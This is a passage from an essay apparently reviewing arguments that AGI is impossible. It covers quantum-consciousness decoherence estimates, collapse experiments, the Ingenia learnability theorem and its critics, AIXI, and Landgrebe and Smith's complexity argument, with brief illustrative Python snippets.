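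For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink of electric charge travelling along the tube, in a superposition of two positions at least a tube's width apart. The nearest ion alone would destroy the superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer, so Tegmark concluded that they are classical processes.

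Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that nobody had proposed the model Tegmark tested. In Orch OR, the two positions of each atomic nucleus are only about the width of a nucleus apart, about ten million times less than Tegmark's 24 nanometres. Using this smaller distance, and treating tubulin as an electric dipole instead of a net charge, they calculated a survival time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. The change in distance accounts for most of the difference from Tegmark's result, because survival time in his formula is inversely proportional to distance. They argued that ordered water and gelled protein around the tubes might extend the survival time to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

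Tegmark's critics were right that he had calculated the wrong superposition, but their own figures are doubtful. They get those figures from Tegmark's formula, which they themselves say wrongly makes superpositions last longer at higher temperatures. They also say that their longer times violate one of the assumptions used to derive the formula. *Quantum Models of Mind* finds a further mistake in how their reply handles temperature. The longest times depend on shielding that nobody has demonstrated.

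Later estimates are still far apart. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) cites a range of 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds. *On the potential of microtubules for scalable quantum computation* models the inside of a microtubule as a cavity and gets about 10⁻⁶ seconds. That would be long enough for the later version of Orch OR if it applied to the superpositions that version needs. Only a measurement can settle this, and Echternach (2026), who is sympathetic to quantum biology, calls for a direct measurement of decoherence times in microtubules as a necessary first step in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*.

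#### Light, energy and anaesthetics

Experiments on microtubules outside the brain have found optical effects that may be quantum. Microtubules contain tryptophan, an amino acid that fluoresces under ultraviolet light. In *Ultraviolet superradiance from mega-networks of tryptophan in biological architectures* (2023), Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues predicted that more than 100,000 tryptophan molecules in microtubule structures could emit light collectively, an effect called superradiance, and their fluorescence measurements agreed. *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy* (2026) uses models to predict that tubulin fluoresces only a few per cent more efficiently when it assembles into microtubules, and measurement errors made such a small effect hard to check. Two 2026 reviews cited by Echternach leave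 open whether classical optics could explain the signals.

*Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* reports that absorbed energy travelled 6.6 nanometres from tryptophan to tryptophan, less than the length of one tubulin dimer, the 8-nanometre unit from which the tubes are built. The anaesthetics etomidate and isoflurane reduced this distance to 5.6 and 5.8 nanometres. Both this work and Babcock's concern electrons excited by ultraviolet light, whereas Orch OR needs superpositions of atomic nuclei across billions of tubulins.

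Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* reports that a drug that stabilises microtubules delayed unconsciousness in rats. Ma and Wang describe broadly similar results in mice, and altered sensitivity to anaesthetics in surgical patients who had taken a related kind of drug as chemotherapy. Wiest (2025) counts such findings as support for Orch OR in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*. The findings are some evidence that microtubules play a part in anaesthesia. But a stabilising drug also changes the cell's scaffolding, so the results are consistent with either a quantum or a classical explanation.

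#### Looking for collapse underground

Lajos Diósi independently reached the same lifetime formula as Penrose and added an equation in which collapse is random. The randomness would jostle charged particles, which would give off faint radiation. Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues searched for this radiation with a germanium detector in Italy's Gran Sasso laboratory (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021).

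The predicted radiation depends on a length R₀, over which the model spreads out each particle's mass. For this detector, the expected number of extra events is about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³, with R₀ in metres. In Penrose's approach, R₀ would be the actual spread in a nucleus's position, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in germanium, which gives roughly 140,000 extra events. The detector recorded 576 events in the relevant energy range, where the physicists expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. They concluded that R₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres. Data from the dark-matter detector XENONnT have since raised this lower limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

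Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), including Diósi, stress in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* that these results rule out his equation with small values of R₀. The results do not test Penrose's lifetime formula, which predicts no radiation on its own.

A larger R₀ saves Diósi's equation but slows collapse, which is a problem for Orch OR. McQueen reports a calculation in which keeping the 25-millisecond lifetime would then require 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, while a human brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons. Penrose instead avoids the radiation by proposing that collapse acts backwards in time, so that the particle was never spread out enough to need a sudden jolt. McQueen notes that this proposal has no exact mathematical formulation yet.

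This matters for AGI because Diósi's collapse is random, and a computer with a source of random numbers can simulate it to any desired accuracy. Finding gravitational collapse in living microtubules would therefore not show that the brain does anything uncomputable. Penrose's argument needs the outcomes of collapse to follow a rule that no program can carry out, and he has not supplied such a rule to test.

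### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Hagan and colleagues mention in a footnote that continuous, analogue processes might also be beyond computation. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann, partly with Eduardo Sontag, made this idea precise by studying neural networks whose units take continuous values and whose connections have fixed strengths, called weights. If all the weights are fractions, such a network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. If the weights can be any real numbers, including those whose digits never end or repeat, some of these networks can compute more, such as the halting function.

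The extra power comes from the weight's digits. If all programs, each with its input, are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a weight can be chosen whose nth binary digit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The network then finds out whether program n halts by reading the answer already stored in the nth digit, but there is no general method for finding the digits.

Reading the nth binary digit means telling apart numbers that differ by about 2⁻ⁿ. If noise disturbs the values by 1 per cent, the network can read only about six or seven digits, and each further digit requires halving the noise. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even arbitrarily small amounts of such noise reduce analogue networks to the power of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory that can compute less than a Turing machine. Neurons are warm and noisy, and they release their chemical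 signals in discrete packets, as Hagan and colleagues point out, which does not suit a theory that depends on unlimited precision.

### How far brain simulation has got

Researchers can also simulate a brain and compare it with the real one. The fruit fly is a good subject because scientists have mapped the wiring of its whole adult brain from electron-microscope images. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of more than 125,000 of its neurons and about 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs, slowly leaked charge and fired when the total reached a threshold. The neurons differed only in their wiring and in the chemical each was predicted to release, which determined whether it excited or inhibited others.

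When Shiu's team activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons make the feeding muscles move, and the team confirmed this by activating neurons in living flies with light. The model also identified a small circuit that flies use to clean their antennae. It left out the shapes of the neurons, direct electrical connections, many slower chemical signals and learning. Its neurons were silent until stimulated, unlike a living fly's.

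Wiring alone does not show how strongly or quickly each neuron responds. Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's motion-detecting pathways by keeping the measured wiring and using machine learning to adjust the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The activity of its simulated neurons agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Other simulations are far larger but harder to check. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections. This showed that a simulation of that size is feasible, but the model's connections are partly estimates because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex.

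The fly results show that simple, computable models can predict some of what a brain does. They are only weak evidence about human reasoning, since none of the models simulates it. A model's failure to match the fly would not show that brains are uncomputable, because each model leaves out so much known biology that the failure would more likely come from a missing part that is computable.

### What would count as evidence

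Behaviour alone could never show that a brain does something uncomputable, because some program could produce any finite record of behaviour. If a mathematician correctly decided a thousand halting problems that had defeated every known program, a program that stored those thousand answers would give the same output.

Evidence that the brain does something uncomputable would have to come from physics. It would have to include a precise law with uncomputable consequences, experiments confirming the law's other predictions, and measurements showing that thinking depends on the process the law describes. Randomness in the brain would not be enough, since a computer can also use a random source, and random bits do not help it solve the halting problem.

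By October 2026 nobody had produced such evidence. Penrose's proposal comes closest, but it lacks the uncomputable law, and nobody has observed the superpositions it needs in a living neuron. Deutsch's principle remains unproven, but no well-tested theory is known to let brains do anything uncomputable. The simulation argument is therefore a good reason to think that a computer could in principle do what a brain does, though it isn't a proof.

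## Proofs that general intelligence cannot be learned or computed

Even if a computer could in principle do what a brain does, people might be unable in practice to build or train one that does. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious attempt to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, but argue that producing a human-like mind by learning from human behaviour is intractable, and that any system that appears in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only resembles a mind.

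Other proofs are meant to show that AGI is uncomputable even in principle, but they rely on a definition of AGI so demanding that it is doubtful whether any human meets it.

### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under better conditions than any real laboratory offers. Each item of Ingenia's data pairs a situation with something a human might do in it. Ingenia can draw these pairs from a distribution D, which determines how often each one comes up. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

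Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of m bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a human might show in situation s. A behaviour picked at random is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. For example, there are 512 behaviours of 9 bits, and if 8 of them are human-like, the chance level is 8/512, or about 1.6 per cent.

The problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given a number K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A such that, with probability at least δ(n),

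Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from D.

K is the memory available to store the program, ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat random choice, and δ(n) is the probability that Ingenia's search succeeds. Both ε(n) and δ(n) only have to be non-negligible, meaning at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d once n is large. If d is 2 and n is 1,000, the search may fail 999,999 times in a million, and when it succeeds, the program need only beat random choice by one in a million.

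The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is still intractable or, more exactly, NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method for solving any NP-hard problem would give quick methods for everything in NP. Nearly all specialists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) predicts that neither people nor machines will settle the question within the blogger's lifetime.

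#### How the proof works

The proof shows that a quick method for AI-by-Learning would also solve another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which is already known to be NP-hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the data are pairs (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit. Whoever has to solve it can sample pairs, receives a number k, and knows that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right y.
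- No program of length at most k, however slow, gives the right y with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(nᶜ), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, the second case means that no short program can beat a coin toss by more than about one part in 10³⁰. The gap between the two cases is large, yet the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. His proof uses a form of encryption, so that a short program can predict y only if it contains enough of a secret.

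The reduction then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K = k. There are two behaviours, one of them right, so the chance level is 1/2.
3. Run M on the samples. It produces a program no longer than k. Test this program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
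4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds with probability 1/n² on each run, then 10n² runs all fail less than once in 20,000 times. Detecting a margin of 1/n takes a number of test samples in proportion to n², so the testing is quick too.
5. If the best program clearly beats chance, the first case holds, because in the second case no such program exists. If it does not, the second case almost certainly holds, because in the first case M would have found a better one.
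6. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result unless every problem in NP has a quick solution.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that AI systems will go on being wrong "in exponentially many situations", however much they improve. They extend the result to single abilities such as language and perception, because each alone has to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because quickly building the pieces and quickly joining them would be a quick way to build the whole, which the theorem excludes.

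### Two short programs

Some rules are easy to learn from examples and others are practically impossible to learn, and a rule's length does not determine which. Both Python functions below take a string of 128 zeros and ones and return a single bit.

```python
def majority(x):
    return 1 if x.count("1") > 64 else 0

def cipher(x):
    block = int(x, 2).to_bytes(16, "big")
    return AES.new(KEY, AES.MODE_ECB).encrypt(block)[0] % 2
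```

The first function returns 1 if more than half of the bits are ones. The second encrypts the string with AES, a standard cipher, and returns one bit of the result. KEY is a secret 128-bit number.

Someone who sees only randomly chosen inputs and their outputs can learn the majority rule by checking how often the bit at each position equals the output. This happens about 53.5 per cent of the time at every position. With 10,000 examples, chance shifts the figure by only about half a percentage point, so the learner can see that all 128 positions matter equally. Adding up the votes then reproduces the function, although the learner has seen almost none of the 2¹²⁸ possible inputs.

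The same count for the cipher gives about 50 per cent at every position, and nobody has found a statistic that does usefully better. A few hundred examples contain enough information to rule out every key except the right one, but the only known way to find it is, in effect, to try the keys. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The difficulty is computational, so more examples would not remove it. Computational Complexity notes that AI and other advances have brought many of the benefits people expected from quick solutions to hard problems, while codes remain unbroken.

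A learning method that worked on every distribution would have to work on the cipher's outputs as well as the majority rule's, so it is unsurprising that no such method is possible. The theorem therefore matters for AGI only if human behaviour is hard to learn in the way the cipher is.

### Human behaviour is one distribution

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D for two different things. When they describe Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method could learn from the distribution of human behaviour and fail on many of the others, so step 2 of the reduction is not justified in giving M the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. *Computational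 Brain & Behavior*, which also published the theorem, published his critique in 2026.

Van Rooij and colleagues state in their appendix that M has to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof works with that requirement, but it shows only that no method can quickly learn every rule that a quick program could follow. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known this since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984.

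Guerzhoy shows that the proof establishes too much by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are labels, the proof still applies, because it assumes nothing about D except that a computer can sample from it. Learning to classify the photographs would then be intractable, yet a neural network did this well in 2012. Because a sceptic might say the network only appeared to succeed, he adds a task that is clearly learnable, which is to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. By the same reasoning, learning this would be intractable too.

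Van Rooij and colleagues infer that human behaviour is hard to learn because a more general problem is hard. This is a familiar mistake, since a problem that is hard in general can have easy special cases. For example, deciding whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a list of conditions is NP-hard in general, but a computer can do it quickly if each condition involves at most two variables. Guerzhoy says he has not proved that human behaviour is easy to learn, and neither side has shown how hard it is.

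Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, reasoning that if the problem their hypothetical engineer Ingenia faces is intractable, the harder one real engineers face must be too. Ingenia does have better data than any real engineer. But Ingenia also has to learn whatever distribution turns up, while a real engineer has to learn only one. Ingenia's problem is therefore easier in some ways and harder in another, so the result doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real problem.

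The evidence that van Rooij and colleagues cite for the formula also does not match it. The formula weights each situation by how often it comes up under D, and the target is only slightly better than random choice. Almost no random string of characters is a sensible reply to a question, so an LLM that often gives replies a person might give is far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues respond to such successes by pointing to stricter tests on which LLMs no longer resemble people, including one on less frequent aspects of language. Those tests can reveal real differences, but rare cases have little weight in the formula, so failing them does not show that a system has missed the theorem's target. The theorem also concerns how the resources needed for learning grow as n increases, and it does not give a length at which learning must fail.

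### Whether the proof can be repaired

A defender could try to show that human behaviour contains something as hard to predict as the cipher, starting from van Rooij and colleagues' claim that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable. Someone who knows the key could work through the cipher by hand, and this would be human behaviour that no learner without the key could predict.

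Guerzhoy, in reply, doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because working memory is limited. People use pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be unnatural. His extreme case is the one-time pad, a code that adds a separate secret random number to each symbol. Nobody could learn to predict its output without the pad, but few people would call this a test of intelligence.

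Other humans could not predict the cipher's output either. A competent person can follow the cipher's instructions when given the key, and a computer can easily do the same. No ordinary definition of AGI includes predicting a particular person's secrets. For the repair to work, someone would have to find a behaviour that is impossible to learn but that a generally intelligent machine needs.

Such a proof would also need a mathematical description of human behaviour, since it cannot be about a distribution that nobody has defined. Guerzhoy thinks even a proof that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary would be very interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues do not offer one. Human behaviour looks highly structured. For instance, a record of people's chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess, which excludes most of the distributions the theorem covers.

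Children grow up to behave like humans after seeing a minute fraction of all possible situations. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child's brain runs a learning method that works on the distribution of human behaviour in a reasonable time. One childhood is not a formal counterexample, because the theorem is about growth with n. But it is hard to see how the theorem could rule out every learning method for a machine without also ruling out the one that children use.

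### No free lunch

No successful learner, including a child, starts from nothing. This follows from David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem, which also rules out a machine able to "learn any task".

Suppose that a rule assigns 0 or 1 to every string of three bits. There are 8 strings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A learner sees the right answers for 6 of the strings and has to guess the other 2. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each way of filling in the two missing answers. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets one of the two right on average over those four rules. So if all rules are equally likely, neither a neural network nor a person can do better on average than a coin toss on cases they have not seen, and the same is true of any other method of learning.

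This does not prove that general learning is impossible, though people sometimes take it that way. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, calls it a common misreading to go from "no algorithm is universally best" to "no better algorithm exists for my problem". In the example, the learner fails because the six answers have no connection with the other two. Most of the 256 rules have no pattern, and in a world made of such rules people would fail as completely as machines. The actual world has regularities, and no theorem about learning could prove or disprove that.

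A learner exploits regularities through its inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, meaning it applied the same small detectors at every place in a picture. A detector for patches of 5 by 5 pixels needs 25 weights for each colour, while a unit connected to every pixel of a picture 224 pixels square would need 50,176. The smaller detector can only detect patterns that are local and mean the same thing wherever they appear, a restriction that suits photographs.

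This is a serious gap in any proof that considers all learning methods on all distributions. A method with the right bias may succeed quickly even where a blind search would take far too long. Guerzhoy concedes that nobody knows which biases would lead to AGI and that people may never find out. That possibility is a better reason for doubt than the theorem, but it is a conjecture about the limits of human ingenuity.

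### Where the head start came from

The human brain's inductive biases come largely from evolution, so someone who accepts that a child learns quickly could argue that the intractable part is finding such a learner. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* contains an earlier result of this kind. It treats the mind as a set of simple rules of thumb and proves that fitting such a set to an environment is intractable, even if the rules evolve together with the environment.

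But people evolved. If fitting a mind to its environment is intractable in general, then the environments on Earth were probably not among the hard cases, or evolution produced a worse fit than the proof requires. Engineers could also build for easier environments or accept a worse fit.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, objects to every argument of this type that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then the physical process that produced them on Earth was an exponentially unlikely event. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt the unproven belief that NP-hard problems have no quick solutions. A simpler response, which fits his own objection to the Ingenia Theorem better, is that the particular problem evolution solved may not have been hard, even if NP-hard problems have no quick general solution.

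Evolution took billions of years and enormous numbers of organisms, and engineers have neither. A method can be efficient in the mathematical sense and still need more computation than anyone can supply, so building general intelligence might be infeasible in practice even if it is possible in principle. Whether it is feasible depends on how much computation evolution used and how much of that engineers can skip, and a proof of NP-hardness does not answer either question.

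In the same paper, Guerzhoy sorts the arguments against language models into claims that a task is uncomputable, intractable or impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, claims that the models cannot represent the solution, and claims that language is not computation at all. He finds that a surprising number are claims about learning. He treats the Ingenia Theorem as the model case because van Rooij and colleagues stated their claim precisely enough for others to find the gap in it.

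### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computing power

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, describes AIXI, an ideal agent that provably cannot exist as a program. At each step, AIXI takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, so it considers every program that could be producing what it has observed. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20 bits. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some future step, assuming it will also choose optimally at every step in between.

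No computer can run AIXI exactly, because AIXI would need to know which programs fit its observations. Some programs run forever without producing the next output, and by the halting proof no general method can identify them. Hutter therefore also defined AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps in each round. AIXI*tl* is computable, but with *l* = 100 it would have to consider about 10³⁰ programs before every action. In 2011 the computer scientist Joel Veness and colleagues built a more practical version by restricting the kinds of model the agent could consider and having it sample possible futures instead of examining all of them. It learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a game like Pac-Man from experience, without being given the rules.

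AIXI weighs every possible explanation of everything it has seen, which no human does. Its uncomputability is therefore not an obstacle to human-level AI, just as the intractability of perfect chess is not an obstacle to a good chess program.

AIXI may not even be the right ideal. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed to measure intelligence by the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with more weight on environments that a short program can describe. But a program's length depends on its language, so someone could design a language in which the shortest programs describe worlds that reward only agents that never move. An agent that never moved would then get a nearly perfect score. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the right choice of language can make any agent optimal on this measure. It contrasts the measure with Pei Wang's definition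 of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. On that definition, an agent that needs infinite computing power is not a model of intelligence, and a proof that nobody can build it has little bearing on AGI.

### Defining AGI as true originality

*On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) defines AGI as the ability to be creative in some field in a way that unlocks capabilities nobody had before. It concludes that no algorithm can show a capability that was not already present in it, so no algorithm can be an AGI.

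The conclusion depends on what "already present" means. If it means that the capability is written into the program, the claim is false, because the learner that worked out the majority rule from 10,000 examples did not contain that rule when it started. If it means that the program and its data together determine the output, the claim is true of any program without a random source, but it does not rule out originality. A newborn's brain, together with everything that later happens to it, may determine what the adult thinks in the same way. To show that people differ, the argument would need the premise that human creativity is not computable, which is the question at issue.

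The idea is much older than AI. In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing replied in 1950 that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of something they were taught.

Most people don't meet this definition either, because they never give a field a capability it lacked, but they are still generally intelligent. A machine that matched them would be an AGI even if it never made a discovery.

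### The Infinite Choice Barrier

Max Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier (2025) defines AGI more conventionally, as an algorithm that performs all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. Its theorem concerns an algorithm that answers every problem in some infinite set too large for any program to list. The paper claims that for every positive number ε, the algorithm's answer to at least one of these problems falls short of the best possible answer by ε or more.

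Even if this were true, it would not show that AGI is impossible. The theorem uses the best possible answer as its standard, but the definition compares the algorithm with humans, who also fall short of that standard. An algorithm could fall short of it on infinitely many problems and still do better than any person on every one of them.

The proof also has a gap. It relies on Rice's theorem, which covers properties that depend only on what a program computes. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can decide in every case which ones do. Schlereth applies this to the property of being close to optimal on every problem and infers that no program has it. But programs can have a property even when no program can decide in every case which ones do. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it doubles its input, but a program that doubles its input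 can be written in one line. Schlereth's theorem also cannot hold for every ε if there is a limit on how bad an answer can be, since an answer cannot miss by 2 if errors range from 0 to 1.

Schlereth adds that an algorithm works with a fixed set of symbols and so can never form a new concept. His example is that an AI trained on Newtonian physics could not arrive at the idea that time is relative. But Einstein wrote down the theory of relativity by combining familiar letters and mathematical signs in a new way, and a fixed set of symbols allows infinitely many combinations. Whether a particular AI would find the right combination depends on how it searches, which is an empirical question.

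He also argues that learning cannot converge for quantities whose extreme values are so common that they have no finite average, as may happen with the returns on radical inventions. A learner cannot estimate the average in such cases, but it can estimate other things. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no average, yet 400 samples are enough to place its midpoint to within about a tenth of the curve's half-width. People who invest in inventions face the same heavy tails and cannot learn the average either.

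Computers share the ability that is supposed to separate humans from machines, which is to make a decision, possibly a wrong one, where no algorithm can settle the question. For example, a program that has failed to find out whether another program halts can stop after an hour and guess. Rice's theorem and the halting proof only rule out a method that is always right, and Schlereth does not claim that humans have one.

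## The argument that living minds are too complex to model

The proofs in the previous section contain almost nothing specific to the human mind, whereas Landgrebe and Smith start from what they think is special about it. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and their October 2026 paper, they argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, which mathematics cannot adequately describe, and that therefore no computer will ever have general intelligence. They do not appeal to anything non-physical, and they do not think faster computers would help.

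### From complex systems to impossibility

Their argument has five steps:

1. A computer runs algorithms, and an algorithm carries out a mathematical model.
2. To have human-level intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces intelligence in people.
3. That system, a human body in its natural and social surroundings, is a complex system.
4. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system, whether by writing equations or by training a neural network.
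5. So no computer will have general intelligence.

A complex system, in their sense, exchanges energy with its surroundings and does not settle into equilibrium. Its parts depend on one another, its behaviour depends on context, and it evolves, so even the range of its possible states changes. A mechanical watch has many parts, but it is only complicated, and equations describe it well.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can model parts of a complex system. They consider an LLM, for example, a computable model that gets syntax mostly right. But they deny that anyone can model a complex system's total behaviour. They think intelligence depends on the whole system, since even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs the brain.

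### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal support for step 4 comes from a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible runs. If X(t) is the value at time t and E[X] is the average over all runs, this means that

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞.

Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who keeps rolling gets an average close to 3.5, and so does a large crowd whose members each roll once. Tossing a coin once and leaving it on the table is not ergodic. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the average over all possible tosses is 1/2, but this coin's average over time is either 0 or 1.

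Landgrebe and Smith use an example from Ole Peters's (2019) work on ergodicity in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, the average over all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, per round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round.

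After 100 rounds the average result is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130 times the stake, while the typical result is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent of the stake. The average is so much higher because a few players win very large amounts. Only about one player in 62,000 wins 71 rounds or more, but these players end with over a million times their stake and account for more than half of the average. About 14 per cent of players win the 56 rounds they need to come out ahead.

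The example shows that an average over a population can be a very bad guide to what will happen to one member of it. It does not show that nobody can model the process, because a few lines of Python do so:

```python
import random

def play(rounds):
    wealth = 1.0
    for _ in range(rounds):
        wealth *= random.choice([1.5, 0.6])
    return wealth
```

The median result of several thousand runs of `play(100)` is about half a per cent of the stake. A learner could even find the rule from one player's records, because dividing each round's wealth by the previous round's gives only 1.5 and 0.6, about equally often. The coin on the table is even easier to model, since anyone who has looked at it can predict it perfectly. Non-ergodicity alone therefore does not rule out an accurate model.

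Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply and write that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack regularity, meaning recurrent patterns. On this account, modelling is impossible because patterns are lacking, but the definition of ergodicity does not establish that they are. Human life contains many recurrent patterns, including grammar, habits and the seasons. Their argument therefore works only if whatever remains after a model has captured these patterns is essential to intelligence, and the mathematics does not show this.

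### From the gamble to training data

Landgrebe and Smith apply ergodicity to machine learning through the way developers estimate errors. Training a network f makes its average error on n examples small. This average is

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures how far the network's output is from it. Developers treat R̂ as an estimate of the error on cases the system will meet later. The estimate is reliable if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. If people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith argue, the later cases will always come from a different distribution, and good results in training will guarantee nothing.

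This treats two different properties as one. In the gamble, wealth is non-ergodic, yet the multiplier has the same distribution in every round. A distribution can also change predictably, as the distribution of temperatures does between January and July.

A model can also work without a guarantee. The program that learned the majority rule from random strings of 128 bits would practically never see a string with 120 ones in training, but it would still give the right answer for one because it had found the rule itself. A network trained on human behaviour may find rules that hold in new conditions, or only shortcuts that work on its examples. Which it finds is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from task to task.

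Landgrebe and Smith predict that LLMs will fail on token sequences (strings of words or pieces of words) that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any paragraph a user types is a new sequence, and LLMs often answer sensibly. It may be true of sequences that are new in some deeper way. Landgrebe and Smith propose testing the prediction with non-ergodic data that developers keep out of training and continually renew, but anyone running the test would first have to define what counts as new.

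People also learn in one set of conditions and act in others. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They are strict materialists, so they must hold that some physical mechanism gives the brain this ability, but they deny that anyone could model that mechanism well enough to put it into a machine.

### Functions and simulated brains

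In 1989 George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that a large enough neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any accuracy. Supporters of neural networks often cite this theorem. Landgrebe and Smith reply that it shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. They add that the world keeps producing inputs outside any fixed region, and that intelligent behaviour may not be a fixed function at all.

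They are right that the theorem does not show that a network can learn general intelligence. Their last point is weaker. A person's answer to the same question can change with context, so it is not a fixed function of the question alone. But it may be a fixed function of the question and everything that came before it, and a network can receive a record of earlier events as part of its input.

They object to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain because Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and physics offers good models mainly of artificial or idealised settings. Their more important, practical objection is that nobody could measure everything needed to simulate a brain from the laws of quantum mechanics. The simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, the equation that governs them, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain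 exchanges energy and information.

But Landgrebe and Smith also write that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable if people knew them. This leaves the simulation argument intact as an argument about what is possible in principle. Although they call AGI "mathematically impossible", here they argue that, in practice, people will never obtain the models.

Any given brain has too many particles to copy atom by atom, but it is much less clear that intelligence depends on that level of detail. The brain replaces many of its molecules while a person goes on thinking, and the fruit-fly simulations left out nearly everything about individual molecules but still predicted which neurons control feeding.

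Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. Both limits also apply to a living person, and a simulated brain that coped with surprises as well as the original would be generally intelligent even if it could not predict them.

### Two meanings of "cannot"

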